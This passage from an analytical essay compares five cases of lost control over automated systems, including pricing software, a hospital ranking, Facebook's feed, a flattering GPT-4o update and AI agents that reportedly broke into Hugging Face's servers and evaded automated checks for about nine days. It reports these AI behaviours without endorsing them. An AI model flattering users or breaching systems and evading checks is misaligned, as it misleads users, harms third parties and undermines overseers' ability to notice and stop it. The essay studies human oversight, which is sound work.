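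| Origin of the effect | Discovered or designed | By-product of a chosen proxy | Accepted | Probably discovered, at least in part | Discovered |
| Noticed in time | No | No | Yes, by staff | Within days | No |
| Someone could stop it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They did | Not as far as anyone has shown | After outsiders found it | Partly, after more than two years | Within a week | Once they knew |
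| Stopping undoes the harm | Only for future sales | Not for patients who missed care | Only partly | Not for decisions already made | Mostly |
| Works against correction | Unknown | No | No | No | Evaded automated checks |
| Severity | Small for each driver | Serious for some patients | Disputed | Unknown | Real but limited |

Whether people noticed in time depends on how quickly the harm happened. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers within about two days, and OpenAI took nine days to find out, which was far too long. OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o in about three days, which may be soon enough to prevent a gradual loss of judgement but is too late for someone who acted on bad advice the first evening. Slow harms allow more time but are harder to see, which is partly why economists needed about three years to detect the rise in petrol margins.

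Facebook got the feedback it needed but didn't act on it. Kroll and colleagues give a similar case from Instagram, which the same company owns. Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that internal researchers had found significant effects on teenage girls' mental health and that the company had systematically ignored the findings. Better monitoring would do little to help if a company ignores what it finds.

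In places with two petrol stations, margins rose substantially only if both used pricing software, so either station could probably have lowered them by switching its software off. That station would have given up some profit, and it may not have known that its software was helping to raise margins.

It is harder to say whether the pricing software worked against correction. If the German software punished price cuts as Calvano's programs did, it would have discouraged a station from charging less, but it could not have stopped anyone from switching it off. The July agents came closer to resisting correction because they worked around security checks, but nobody has shown that they resisted attempts to shut them down.

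### How the four views would judge the cases

The verdicts below are the author's own, reached by applying the four views. The grades in the column for loss of control as a matter of degree depend on how long each failure lasted, including the time people took to notice it, and not on how much damage it did.

| | Control is lost only when there is no way back | Loss of control is a matter of degree | People lose control when they can't reach their own goals | The company is in control and answers for the proxy |
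|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol prices | Not lost | Partly lost, for years | Drivers lost a little | Stations in control, perhaps with their supplier |
| Hospital ranking | Not lost | Partly lost, until outsiders found the fault | Patients who missed care lost some | Maker and hospitals in control |
| Facebook's feed | Not lost | Hardly lost by Facebook | Some users lost some | Facebook in control |
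| GPT-4o update | Not lost | Slightly lost, for days | Some users may have lost some | OpenAI in control |
| Hugging Face break-in | Not lost | Largely lost, for about nine days | Hugging Face lost it over its servers, and OpenAI over its test | OpenAI answers for it, but holders of the view disagree about whether it kept control |

The first and last columns nearly match, but people who hold the strict view would take this as a reason to look elsewhere for emergencies, while those who hold the company view would take it as a reason to ask who should pay.

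For petrol prices, the disagreement is partly about whether drivers ever had any control to lose. On the goals-based view they did, because they could buy petrol at a competitive price before the software arrived. But on that view an ordinary cartel would also take away their control. The problem for the company view is that each station set its own price, but perhaps neither chose the high price they reached together. Responsibility would be much easier to assign if the supplier had designed the software to avoid price wars.

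The hospital case would score high if the second column measured harm instead of persistence, because the ranking may have kept a very large number of ill patients from getting help. Its persistence score falls sharply once the researchers explain the problem, because the repair was simple.

The goals-based test gives different results for different users of GPT-4o. The model gave comfort to users who wanted it, but users who wanted an honest opinion of a business plan didn't get one and may not have been able to tell.

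Views differ most on the break-in, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents on any day but didn't know that it needed to. Adding a time limit, as Carlucci and colleagues do, seems the best way to settle this. With the monitoring it had, OpenAI could not have stopped the agents in time to protect Hugging Face, so by that test it lost control of them for several days and then regained it.

### A system that its operator could stop and never does

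Suppose a company, unlike OpenAI in July, knows that its feed makes many users miserable. Its engineers could replace the proxy in a day, and unlike the system in a takeover, the feed would do nothing to prevent them. Most of the eight questions therefore have reassuring answers. Only the fifth, whether anyone stops the system, has a bad one, because the company keeps the proxy for 20 years to make money.

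In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios for losing control, the people in charge recognise that they should shut a system down but are unwilling to, because they depend on it. They may need its revenue or services, powerful investors may object, or managers may have staked their reputations on it. These people are the controller in the control loop, and if they never shut the system down, it keeps running just as it would if they couldn't.

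That would make every stubborn company a case of lost control, which seems too hasty a conclusion. A better test, drawn from the idea behind tracking, is to ask what the company would do if its reasons were stronger. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who discuss a person with agoraphobia. He sees someone in the street who needs help and agrees that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes this extremely difficult. Although he is physically able to walk, he lacks the kind of control that would make him responsible for staying indoors.

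Unlike this man, a company that would change its feed if the harm doubled, if advertisers left or if a court ordered it to does respond to reasons. It has decided that the present ones aren't strong enough, so it is in control and should answer for that decision. Facebook seems to be such a company, since it eventually stopped counting the angry emoji. But if no realistic reason would make a company stop, because it would collapse without the feed or because nobody inside it could get the decision approved, saying that it "could" stop means very little.

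Even if the company controls the feed, others may not. Suppose that changing the feed would at first cost the company $10 million a year, and that a regulator can fine it up to $50 million a year for refusing. The threat of a fine would then be enough to make the company change the feed. After ten years, the company has built its whole business around the feed, and changing it would cost $500 million a year, so paying the fine is cheaper. The engineers could still change the feed in a day, but the regulator can no longer make the company do it. Users could never change it, except by persuading someone who could.

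The legislature could raise the maximum fine to $600 million, so on the strict view control could clearly still be restored. That would stop being possible only if the legislators became as dependent as the company, for instance because they couldn't win elections without the feed. Even then, people could still switch the feed off, and it would still be optimising clicks. Control would have failed first for the users, then for the regulator and finally for the legislature, and at each level people could have pointed to someone above them who was still able to act.

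A regulator can test whether a system is slipping out of human control before it does. It could require a large platform to run its feed on a different proxy in one region for a month each year, and to publish what the change cost. If the company manages this easily, it can't later claim that it had no choice. If the cost rises every year, the regulator will know that its power to intervene is shrinking while it can still act.
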